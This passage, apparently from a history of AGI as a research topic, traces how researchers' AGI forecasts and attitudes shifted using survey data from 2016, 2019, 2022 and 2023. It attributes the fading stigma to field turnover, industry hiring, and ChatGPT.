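In the years before 2020, AGI became easier to talk about while the average researcher's forecast barely changed. This counts against the explanation that researchers stopped laughing because they came to believe AGI was close. When Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the 2016 survey answers with their own method, the date for even odds of AGI was 2058, and in their 2019 survey it was 2060. They also recontacted people from the earlier survey. The 49 whose answers they could match had moved their date later, from 2062 to 2076, although a group that small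 could have shifted by chance.

A second shift came later, when forecasts moved to earlier dates. AI Impacts received 2,778 responses to its October 2023 survey, a 15% response rate. Respondents gave even odds that all human occupations would be fully automatable by 2116, while the previous year's respondents had said 2164. ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys. People who date the end of the stigma to ChatGPT are probably noticing this second shift, which made both the goal and near forecasts more respectable.

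Turnover probably explains part of the earlier change. The median respondent in 2016 had a career of only six years, so about half had entered the field since roughly 2010. These newcomers had no memory of the AI winters, and a senior professor's fear of another would have meant little to them. Two-thirds of all respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first. The field was also growing quickly. At the same two conferences, the number of authors the survey teams contacted rose from 1,634 for 2015 to 2,652 for 2018.

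After Google bought DeepMind and rich donors backed OpenAI, researchers had a more practical reason to stop mocking AGI, because they might offend a future employer. Some people who had scoffed at Legg did later apply to DeepMind. Ben Goertzel's AGI conference, which had little to do with deep learning, also grew, so not all of the new interest came from the large laboratories.

Scorn for AGI did not disappear. In October 2025, MIT Technology Review published *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025), which links belief in AGI to magical thinking, much as critics did in 2010. Heaven also argues that the belief serves the interests of powerful technology companies, whereas in 2010 critics of AGI had no powerful companies to accuse.
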